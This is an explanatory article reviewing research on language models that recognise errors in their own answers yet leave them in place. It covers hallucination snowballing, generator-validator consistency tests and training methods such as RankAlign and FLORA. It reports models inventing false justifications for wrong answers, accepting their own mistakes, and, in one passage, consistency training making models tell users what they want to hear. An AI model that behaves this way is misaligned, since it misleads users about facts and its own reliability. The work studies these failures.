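# Language models that identify errors in their own output but fail to fix them

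## What it means for a model to recognise an error and leave it in place

A large language model can give a wrong answer and yet reject that answer, or the argument for it, when asked about it separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. Both often answered wrongly and then defended the answer with a false claim. When given the false claim on its own, ChatGPT rejected it 67% of the time and GPT-4 87% of the time.

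The study used three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was prime. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. Each question in the third set gave twelve one-way flights and was about whether some series of them led from one city to another, and none did. The correct answer is the same throughout each set, so a model that gets a question wrong tends to support its answer with a specific claim that can be checked, such as a factorisation or a flight that is not on the list.

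When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and factorised it as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Averaged over the three sets of questions, ChatGPT answered 60% wrong and GPT-4 83%. ChatGPT recognised an average of 67% of its errors and GPT-4 87%, but ChatGPT's rate varied widely, from 97% of its invented routes to only 37% of its false factorisations.

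Two features of the design limit what these figures show. First, the models rejected the supporting claim, which is not the same as rejecting the answer, because even if 13 does not divide 9677, some other number might. Second, nobody asked the models to revise anything. The study therefore shows that models write text they reject elsewhere, but not that they leave a wrong answer in place after rejecting it in the same text. People describe both as recognising an error and leaving it in place, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

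These models date from 2023. For the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its false claims, and reran the OpenAI models in March 2024, when the averages had risen to 91% and 93%. All of these systems are now far behind the best ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, though the design of the test remains more relevant.

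### How a model answers and how it judges

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once the system has picked "all", every later probability depends on it. A model working this way cannot delete what it has written and can only retract it by adding more text.

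Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to the first word of the answer. GPT-4 opened with Yes or No 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%, so the models had to settle the question in a single step. On standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer (the network design behind these models) cannot test large primes or trace routes through large graphs in one step, so some of the opening words were bound to be wrong. The wrong word then stayed in the text, and the best-fitting continuation of "No, 9677 is not prime" is a factorisation, even a false one. The 2024 version of the paper adds a conjecture that training data contains few examples of writers retracting a mistake, because people revise while they draft but finished text seldom shows the revisions.

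Newer models show a similar tendency in long factual replies. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in the Qwen3 family, one unsupported claim made the next more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The effect remained after controlling for hard topics by keeping only replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The larger models fabricated less to begin with. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

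A language model judges an answer the same way it writes one, by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence's sentiment by putting it in a prompt and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If the prompt instead contains a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, the model predicts "yes" or "no". Researchers call the model a generator when it produces answers and a validator when it judges them. Both roles use the same parameters with different prompts, but nothing in the procedure forces the two outputs to agree, so researchers have to measure how far they do. When they say that a model "recognises" an error, they usually mean only that it outputs the correct verdict when asked.

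Chance complicates any such measurement. According to *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, always choosing the most likely token can make text repetitive, so systems often choose at random from the more likely ones. The same question can then get a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. A model that corrects its answer on a second try may only have sampled again, and *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) says this often accounts for reported gains from self-correction. Any repair should therefore be compared with the resampling baseline, the success rate of a fresh attempt that uses no knowledge of the error. Random sampling does not explain the snowballing results, though, because Zhang and colleagues used the most likely token throughout their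 main runs, and adding randomness barely changed the error rates.

Error rates fell when the model wrote before it answered. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of each question cut ChatGPT's average error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. But the prompt gave mixed results with LLaMA-2-70B-chat, and when Zhang and colleagues combined three questions into one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 again failed more than half the time.

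Developers have since built this habit into reasoning models, which get extra training, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach a good result), to write a long trace before answering. A hasty first word matters much less in these models, but an early wrong idea in the trace can have the same effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b guessed that a man had gained recognition from the AI society AAAI "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and grew more confident. The answer can also contradict the trace, a problem that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists among the known failures of these models.

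In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had models solve visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. They examined 293 failed attempts by three reasoning models with public traces (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B). In 58 of these, the trace reached all or most of the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of those 58, the model then went back to the wrong belief it had started with. In one puzzle, the model has to predict where a falling block will land. It computes the right cell and states it as its conclusion, but then submits the cell it first picked because it is unsure how far the block falls.

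This is much closer to seeing the correction and ignoring it than anything in the 2023 study. But the sample contains only failures, so 36 out of 58 doesn't measure how often these models discard a correct solution. Attempts in which the model found the solution and used it would normally have succeeded and been excluded. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels, although one of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 92%. A milder reading of the falling block example is also possible, in which the model was undecided between two answers and chose the wrong one.

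### Detection, localisation and repair

"Correcting an error" covers several tasks, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines them for mathematics problems. Detection means saying whether a given solution to a problem is correct. Localisation means naming the first wrong step in an incorrect solution. Correction, or repair, means producing a new solution that ends in the right answer.

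Localisation is the easiest of these to overlook, because a model can re-solve the problem from scratch and reach the right answer without finding the fault in its old one. A test of localisation therefore has to prevent re-solving. One prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells the model that its answer is wrong, forbids it to re-solve the problem, and asks only for the number of the step where the reasoning first went wrong, rather than a later step where the effects appear.

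Leaving localisation aside, detection and repair give four combinations, and all of them occur.

| | Fixes the error | Does not fix it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detects the error** | In a few cases Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit its initial mistake and revise its answer. | GPT-4 supports a wrong answer with 9677 = 13 × 745, and elsewhere denies that 13 is a factor. |
| **Does not detect it** | In Li's test, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of its 148 wrong solutions but had flagged only 15 as wrong. | GPT-4 names Willis Smith as a senator who attended Dartmouth, and confirms it when asked again. Smith never did. |

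The Claude 3 Haiku entry is calculated. Even if the model repaired every solution it had flagged, at least 28 of its 43 repairs were to solutions it had not called wrong. The entry for 9677 is subject to the caveat above that GPT-4 rejected the factor in a session where it had no answer to correct.

You can't tell which row a reply belongs in from a correct final answer alone. *PHRBench* (2026), a test of 18 models, addresses the same problem in a related setting, where the experimenters, not the model, introduce the false statement. It scores how a reply treats the false statement (accepting it, working around it or correcting it) separately from whether the final answer is right. A model can accept the falsehood and still answer correctly, or correct it and still answer incorrectly. Relatively few replies both corrected the falsehood and gave the right answer.

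### What might explain the gap

The top right cell of the table raises the central question for the rest of the research, which is whether the knowledge a model shows when it judges has any effect on what it produces. A high detection score alongside a low repair score is not enough to answer this, because at least four different situations would produce that combination.

A model that rejects its own false claim may be guessing rather than recognising an error. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to check only false claims, so a model that answered No to every question about divisibility would have scored 100% on the prime numbers. The March 2024 rerun gives some reason to suspect such guessing, because GPT-4 wrongly answered No for 494 of the 500 primes and then rejected its own factorisation 478 of those 494 times. A tendency to answer No to questions about numbers would explain both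 figures, but not the results on flights, where the wrong answer was Yes and the right verdict was No. ChatGPT in 2023 clearly had no such tendency, since it accepted most of its false factorisations. Still, a model's verdicts are little evidence that it recognises errors unless someone has also measured how often it rejects true claims.

The model may instead be unable to do better, since recognising that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one. When users asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, for the seahorse emoji, it offered one emoji after another and retracted each. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* quotes it breaking off with "No—hold on" after a unicorn. Its rejections were correct, but it had no right emoji to offer because, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* points out, a seahorse emoji has never existed. It could only have answered correctly by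 saying so. Lack of ability may well explain the wrong first word in the snowballing study, where the problem needed more than one step. It is a weaker explanation for the false factor that came next, which GPT-4 could reject with a one-word answer when asked.

The third possibility is that the model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view, hypothesising that models make false claims to stay consistent with what they have already written. Their experiment cannot establish this, because a correct verdict in a separate session shows only that the model can produce the information in response to one prompt. It does not show whether the information was active while the model was writing the wrong answer or, if it was, whether it could have changed that answer.

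The prompt or the answer format may make a model look less or more capable than it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers from six frontier models on the same items, and the multiple-choice scores overstated the models' competence. Since validators mostly choose between "correct" and "incorrect" while generators write freely, some of the gap between them could come from the format alone. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a wrong step identical and changed only the label for where it came from, which affected whether the model explicitly flagged the error. In the snowballing study, adding a five-word step-by-step prompt was enough for GPT-4 to get 96% of the questions right, so most of its failures on the plain version came more from being led to answer at once than from being unable to work out the answer.

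## Testing whether a model accepts its own answers

The snowballing study asked models to check only false claims. A more general test asks a model whether each answer it gives is correct, including the right ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test. It measures generator-validator consistency, which is how far a model's judgements of answers agree with the answers it produces. In the paper's opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" and then replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15.

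### The procedure, its flaw and the repair

For each item, the test has four steps:

1. The experimenter puts the item into a template that requests an answer, for instance a more humorous version of a sentence. This is the generator query.
2. The model writes a response.
3. The experimenter puts the item and the response into a second template, which asks whether the response is right (here, whether it is more humorous than the original). This is the validator query, and the model gets it as a separate prompt.
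4. The model gives a verdict v, which counts as 1 for yes and −1 for no.

The simplest consistency score is the share of items for which the model says yes when asked whether its own answer is correct. Li and colleagues noticed that a model can score 100% by always saying yes, whatever the answer.

They fixed the flaw by using a random variable r, equal to 1 or −1, to vary which verdict is consistent. In some tasks, the generator is asked for a correct answer if r = 1 and an incorrect one if r = −1, so the validator should sometimes say no. In the other tasks, the validator chooses between two texts labelled A and B, and r determines which label the text it should prefer gets. In both cases, c = 1 if v = r, and a validator that ignores the content scores about 50%.

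The repair changes what the test measures, because many of the wrong answers are now wrong on purpose. A model that recognises an error it made on request may still miss the errors it makes by accident. An item can also be inconsistent because the model, as generator, wrote a correct answer when asked for a wrong one.

The test covered six tasks. The table gives percentages for three of the four models, which Li and colleagues ran in June 2023.

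| Task | Generator | Validator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gives a right and a wrong answer to a sum | Is this computation correct? | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | Changes one number in an equation to hit, or miss, a target | Does it come to the target? | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | Replies harmlessly or harmfully | Is this reply harmful? | – | – | 51.6 |
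| Prompt prioritisation | Writes as a persona whose beliefs conflict with the task | Which of two personas wrote this? | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | Gives a right and a misleading answer | Which of the two is right? | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | Rewrites a sentence in a given style | Which text has more of the style? | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Average | | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

The fourth model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, averaged 77.0%. The OpenAI averages leave out harmful questions, to which those models always gave the same stock reply. Results also varied widely by task. GPT-4 agreed with itself on about 95% of trivia questions, but its agreement on personas was close to the rate expected by chance.

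More recent models still disagree with themselves on some tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) ran twelve tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts. It rescaled agreement as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.89 when models judged their own examples of a concept. It was 0.40 when models rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. When models wrote a deliberately incomplete justification and then judged whether it was incomplete, agreement was −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

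Even after rescaling, a validator that answered "yes" to everything would score a perfect 1 on ten of the twelve tests, because the consistent verdict on those tests is always "yes". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) guards against this by requesting either an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then asking whether the result is an instance. Its incoherence score, which is twice the share of mismatches, ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, meaning that 1% to 32% of items were mismatches.

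### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and then judge their own answers, with the simple yes/no scoring.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers it accepts | 29 | 50 |
| Right answers it rejects | 1 | 40 |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 66 | 2 |
| Wrong answers it rejects | 4 | 8 |
| **Accuracy** | **30%** | **90%** |
| **Consistency** | **95%** | **52%** |

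Model A almost always agrees with itself and is usually wrong, because its validator accepts the same mistakes that its generator makes. Model B is usually right, but its validator rejects 40 correct answers along with 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Every rejection lowers B's consistency, including those that catch an error. Training B to accept everything would raise its consistency to 100% and its share of correct verdicts from 58% to 90%, but it would no longer catch any errors.

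A perfect validator would agree with a generator as often as the generator was right, so 100% under this scoring is ideal only for a model that makes no mistakes. The repaired scoring does not solve this problem. One of the trivia questions asks for Bruce Willis's real first name, which is Walter. If a model gave John as the right answer and Walter as the misleading one, then chose John again, it would count as consistent.

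In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh prompt. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers had each one judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the question again did not help much, since 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In this study, the models seem to have accepted their wrong answers mostly because they made the same mistakes when judging as when answering.

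Some evidence suggests that the same holds when comparing stronger models. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as real errors. The more consistent models reproduced more of them, even after controlling for scores on a medical exam. The fitted coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so the odds of reproducing a mistake roughly triple between chance-level and perfect consistency. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence that consistency is harmful, because there were only ten models and much of the effect depends on the incomplete-justification test. But it does count against using consistency as a proxy for reliability.

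### Training on pairs that agree

Li and colleagues also tried to make a model more consistent. Their method, consistency fine-tuning, doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. It runs the test on many questions and discards every pair in which the two roles disagree. It then trains the model to give higher probability to both the answer and the verdict in each remaining pair. The improved model can generate new pairs for another round.

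Three rounds of training on the filtered pairs raised Alpaca-30B's consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting figure is higher than the 59.9% in the table because the model now wrote out its steps on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs produced a consistency of only 63.4%, so the gain came from the filtering. The improvement also carried over to trivia questions from a different dataset, where consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1%.

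The effect on accuracy was less even. After three rounds, the validator improved on five of the six tasks, for example from 74.3% to 82.9% on arithmetic and from 85.7% to 96.7% on harmful questions. On plan arithmetic, it fell slightly from 97.0%. The generator's largest gain by far was on personas, where its score rose from 41.8% to 83.7%. It gained six points on arithmetic and eight on harmful questions, but barely changed on trivia (66.3% to 67.5%) or style (89.2% to 88.4%).

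Consistency can rise during training while accuracy falls, as happened on plan arithmetic, so the consistency score alone is not enough to track progress. The generator's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.1% in the first round, then fell to 47.5% by the third. Between the first and third rounds, consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%.

Li and colleagues argue that a model can learn from its own unchecked output because keeping only the consistent answers filters the data. An answer is more likely to be right if both roles agree on it. On trivia, the consistent answers matched the reference about 10% more often than the inconsistent ones. If one role is much stronger than the other, the pairs that remain mostly reflect the stronger role, and only the weaker one improves. If both are poor, there is little good data to select. In the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency on style transfer rose from 60.7%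 to 82.2%, while the quality of the rewrites fell from 61.2% to 59.8%.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this kind of training as one case of a general method that scores how well a set of a model's outputs fit together. They recommend adding a weighted version of that score to an ordinary objective based on correct data or rewards, because a model trained on the score alone can satisfy it in trivial ways. But they cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. There is also a philosophical case against rewarding consistency for its own sake.

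### Comparing scores over many candidates

A yes/no verdict on one answer per question leaves out most of the information in a model's probabilities. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter test that compares the model's two roles, writing answers and judging them, over a set of candidate answers that includes ones the model would be unlikely to write.

Each candidate gets two scores. The validator score is log(P(yes) / P(no)) when the prompt asks whether the candidate is correct. The generator score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model begins its answer with the candidate's first token. Both are log-odds, which are positive when the outcome is more likely than not. The test computes the correlation between the two scores across all questions and candidates. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0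 means they have no linear relationship.

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows both kinds of mismatch. It answers yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, yet it is unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. The original test would detect the olive mismatch but miss the poodle one, because the model would complete the poodle sentence with some other word and the experimenter would never ask about "mammal".

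This is why a model can pass the first test and fail the second. On LAMBADA, a dataset where the model supplies the last word of a passage, Gemma-2-2B accepted 90.5% of its own answers, but the correlation was only 0.061. Every candidate in that dataset is correct, so the low figure means that how readily the model would write a correct answer is almost unrelated to how firmly it would accept it. Consistency fine-tuning does little to raise the correlation. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it raised Gemma's acceptance of its own answers from 80.9% to 99.9%, but the correlation only from 0.194 to 0.201. These acceptance rates use the simple scoring that rewards a validator for always saying yes, which may be much of what the model learned.

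Conversely, a model can order the candidates sensibly and still reject nearly everything it writes. Llama-3.2-3B accepted only 5.0% of its own answers about which category a thing belongs to, yet the correlation was 0.785. Lowering every validator score by the same amount can turn every yes into a no without changing the correlation, so the stricter test cannot replace the first one.

RankAlign is also the name of a training method that targets this correlation. It takes two candidates, w and l, for which the generator gives w the clearly higher probability, and trains the validator to put them in the same order. The loss for the pair is

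−log σ(β × [log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l)])

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the validator is equally ready to say yes to both candidates. It falls to 0.13 if the validator favours w by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it favours l by 2. Repeating this over thousands of pairs pulls the validator's ordering towards the generator's.

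The correlation rose by an average of 0.318 across models and tasks. Gemma's rose from 0.764 to 0.942 on categories, from 0.194 to 0.568 on TriviaQA, and from 0.061 to 0.600 on LAMBADA. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried training the generator to follow the validator, which worked less well.

Some of the gains came with large drops in performance elsewhere. The loss depends only on which of two candidates gets the stronger yes, so it doesn't ensure that the validator says yes to correct answers and no to wrong ones. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct accepted none of the correct TriviaQA answers, down from 64.3%, although its correlation had risen from 0.193 to 0.654. Training can also make the generator worse, because both roles share the same parameters. Gemma's score for ranking the correct TriviaQA answer near the top of its predictions dropped from 52.8 to 9.6 out of 100. Pulling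 the validator towards the generator makes sense only where the generator is more accurate.

### When many answers are right

A perfect correlation between generator and validator scores may be the wrong target. A generator's probabilities must add up to 1, so correct answers split the probability between them, while a validator can accept all of them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. There are seven right answers, but a sensible speaker would name helium more often than oganesson. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", also split the probability. A low generator score may therefore mean only that an answer is uncommon.

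Rodriguez and colleagues define an ideal agent to work out what agreement should look like. The agent has a belief about which answers are correct. It is consistent if its validator accepts exactly the answers it believes are correct and its generator gives probability only to them. The generator may still favour some of these answers heavily over others. If the agent is uncertain which set of answers is correct, its validator's probability for an answer is the total probability of the sets that include it.

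From this they derive a relation between the two roles. Let V be the validator's probability that an answer is correct, G the probability of giving that answer when asked for a correct one, and W the probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. A consistent agent gives the answer as correct only if it believes it, so G = V × a, where a is how often the agent picks this answer when it believes it to be correct. Similarly, W = (1 − V) × b, where b is how often it picks this answer, on a request for a wrong one, when it believes it to be incorrect. Dividing one by the other gives

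V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a)

If an answer is equally common in both situations, b / a is about 1 and can be ignored. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that helium is a noble gas and 99% sure that oganesson is, but picks helium 40% of the time and oganesson 0.1% of the time. Then G is 0.396 for helium and only 0.00099 for oganesson. But W is 0.004 for helium and 0.00001 for oganesson, so G / W is 99 for both, which matches the validator's odds of 99 to 1.

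The corrected generator score is therefore log G − log W. A version that takes less computation subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question, instead of log W. Both are approximations, because language models don't have the coherent beliefs of the ideal agent and nobody can measure b / a directly.

The correction helped before any training. One task, IFEval, gives models writing instructions such as producing an email with at least ten placeholders. Gemma-2-9b-it's raw generator scores separated replies that followed the instructions from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.575, and the correction that needs less compute raised this to 0.810. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Some of the apparent disagreement between the roles therefore came from using uncorrected generator scores.

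The training method, FLORA, trains the generator so that its corrected scores rank the answers to a prompt in the same order as the validator's scores. RankAlign does the reverse. FLORA also trains both roles on labelled examples, where available, to keep them accurate. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, FLORA raised Gemma-4-31b-it's generator AUROC to 0.942, compared with 0.869 for RankAlign. The correlation reached 0.763, compared with 0.490 for consistency fine-tuning, the next best method. Without the frequency correction during training, these figures fell to 0.879 and 0.602, so the labels do not explain the whole gain.

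RankAlign had slightly higher correlations than FLORA on category membership, and ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers gave Qwen-3.5-9B a better generator AUROC on HumanEval than FLORA did (0.941 against 0.889). FLORA's results also depended heavily on the choice of correction. On IFEval, training Gemma-2-9b-it with the version that needs less compute gave an AUROC of 0.851, while training with log W gave 0.608, below the untrained model's 0.782. FLORA raised validator accuracy on the coding and writing tasks and lowered it by up to 2.5 points on categories, so it avoided the kind of collapse that RankAlign produced on TriviaQA.

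All of these results concern fixed sets of candidate answers, many written by other models. FLORA makes a model's generator scores agree better with its judgements of those candidates, but Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that FLORA improves the answer the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token.

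## Comparing how well a model judges with how well it produces

A consistency score measures whether a model's generator and validator roles agree, but not which role it performs better. That comparison matters more for repair, because the validator can improve on the generator's answers only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have often assumed that it can, since checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one.

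### Why checking should be easier, and when it isn't

For facts, the assumption that judging is easier than producing fits what psychologists know about memory. People often recognise a name on a list that they could not recall unaided. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that language models show a similar difference. A model gives a verdict by choosing between a few tokens, but to produce an answer it has to choose repeatedly from its whole vocabulary, and any of those choices can be wrong.

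For problems with a definite solution, the assumption that checking is easier than finding comes from the theory of computation. Following a proof line by line is easier than finding it. Computer scientists know a fast way to check a completed sudoku of any size, but no fast way to complete one. The P versus NP question is whether finding a solution to such problems is really harder than checking one.

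Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is their reply to the objection that a model that understood its mistakes would not have made them.

That reply works only if the answer can be checked without solving the problem again, for example by substituting a proposed value into an equation. Jin and colleagues point out that questions about images often lack such a check, because the validator has to find the same detail in the scan as the generator did. Trivia can be similar, since a model that never learned a fact has nothing to compare a proposed answer with. Some answers are hard even for people to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, where checking a proposal raises economic questions that may be no easier than the original one.

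### Generator, discriminator and critic

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made an early attempt to measure the difference between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them. They trained language models to answer questions, judge whether an answer has flaws (discrimination), and describe a flaw in words (critique). Each model learned all three together, so any knowledge it used to produce answers should also have been available when it judged them. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. They also used four tasks with known answers, including six-digit addition, multiple-choice reading comprehension (RACE) and 3-SAT, which asks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula.

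Accuracy at producing answers can't be compared directly with accuracy at judging them, because guessing scores 50% on a yes/no verdict and close to zero on an open question. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured both by answer quality, using a method called best-of-N. The generator's score is the quality of a single answer, and the judge's score is the quality of the answer it picks from N answers written by the model. To score the critic, the model critiques each answer, a human (or a program, on the tasks with known answers) decides whether the flaw is real, and the answer with the least serious flaw is selected.

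The experiments used N = 2, meaning the judge chose between two answers, and mostly compared the chosen answer with a single one from the pair. A judge that picks at random wins 50% of these comparisons, and a perfect judge wins at most 75%, because half the time the chosen answer is compared with itself, which counts as half a win. Both answers are to the same question, so knowing which questions are hard doesn't raise a judge's score.

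Choosing among answers by discrimination or critique beat producing a single answer on every task the models could do at all. The negative gaps in this study were between discrimination and critique. Critiques led to better choices than the discriminator on addition and reading comprehension. The discriminator did better on summaries and 3-SAT, and its lead on summaries did not shrink in larger models.

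Saunders and colleagues interpret that lead as a sign that the models detected flaws they did not put into words. But they also mention a less interesting possibility, that the discriminator learned to recognise the writing style of people whose summaries tend to have flaws. The comparison slightly favours the critic, since someone else filters out its invalid critiques.

### Two results against the expectation

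The first challenge came from a comparison with people. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models acquire the ability to produce expert-like output without the understanding that a human would need to produce it. Write g for performance at producing and u for performance on tests of understanding. Their hypothesis for a given task is

g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

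That is, a person who produces as well as the model should understand better than it does, by more than some margin ε.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tests understanding in two ways. In the selective test, the model picks the right response from several candidates. In the interrogative test, it answers questions about something it has written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

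On 10 of the 13 language datasets in the selective test, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced better answers than people but was worse at choosing the correct answer. Both models did so on 7 datasets. The interrogative test showed a similar pattern, but West and colleagues did not measure how well people answer questions about their own writing and assumed they would do so almost perfectly.

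These results compare models with humans, so they do not show that a model judges worse than it produces. In the image tests, the systems that chose between pictures scored higher than the system that drew them, but the result still counted as support for the paradox because people chose better than the systems did. One system drew the pictures and others chose between them, and most of the candidates in the selective test were also not the model's own answers.

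Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared each model with itself. The model writes several answers to a question, then sees them together in a new prompt (with four answers in the published examples) and picks the best. S_gen is the average score of an answer drawn at random from the set, and S_disc is the average score of the answer the model picks. The difference is

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

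Both scores use the same answers and the same marking, so a positive value means the model scored higher at judging its answers than at producing them. The table gives S_gen → S_disc, in percent, for some of the 14 models.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
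| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

By the paper's count, models showed no statistically significant advantage in judging over producing in 54 of 56 comparisons. The two exceptions were LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points.

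This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because failing to reject the hypothesis that judging is no better than producing does not establish it. The strongest models judged slightly better than they produced in almost every comparison. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues found larger gains on trivia, of 5.8 points for Flan-T5-XXL and 4.2 for Flan-UL2, two models first trained to restore damaged text instead of continuing it. Choosing also cannot help when the candidate answers are all right or all wrong, so GPT-4-turbo could have gained at most 6.4 points on school maths.

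### Prompt format or candidates that are too alike

Some of the poor judging in *Self-[In]Correct* was a failure to follow instructions. LLaMA-2-7B gave an invalid reply to 25.8% of the trivia prompts, for instance by not naming one of the numbered options, and these replies were scored as if it had chosen the worst candidate. When Jiang and colleagues let it copy out the answer instead of giving a number, S_disc rose from 20.2% to 29.3%. So roughly half of its 17-point deficit depended on the reply format.

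Other changes of format made less difference. Doubling the worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's DG-DIFF on school maths from −5.9 to −5.8, and tripling them raised it to −3.9, but adding examples slightly lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's DG-DIFF. When the 70B chat model scored each candidate separately, its accuracy was 37.9%, against 36.6% when it saw them together and 42.5% for a random pick. Format therefore explains some of the worst results, but not why models generally judge no better than they produce.

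The similarity between the candidates mattered much more. Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided the wrong maths answers by 100. DG-DIFF rose in both cases, and on trivia the models now judged far better than they produced. West and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong options were off-topic but only 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate in both cases.

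The models could therefore pick the correct option, at least when the wrong ones were easy to rule out. This does not show that models can judge their own answers. A model's own mistakes are usually plausible to it, so hard options are a more realistic test than easy ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the comparison a general definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. Let a validator g score those answers, and give more weight to the ones it scores highly, or simply discard the rest. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

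gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g) − J(f)

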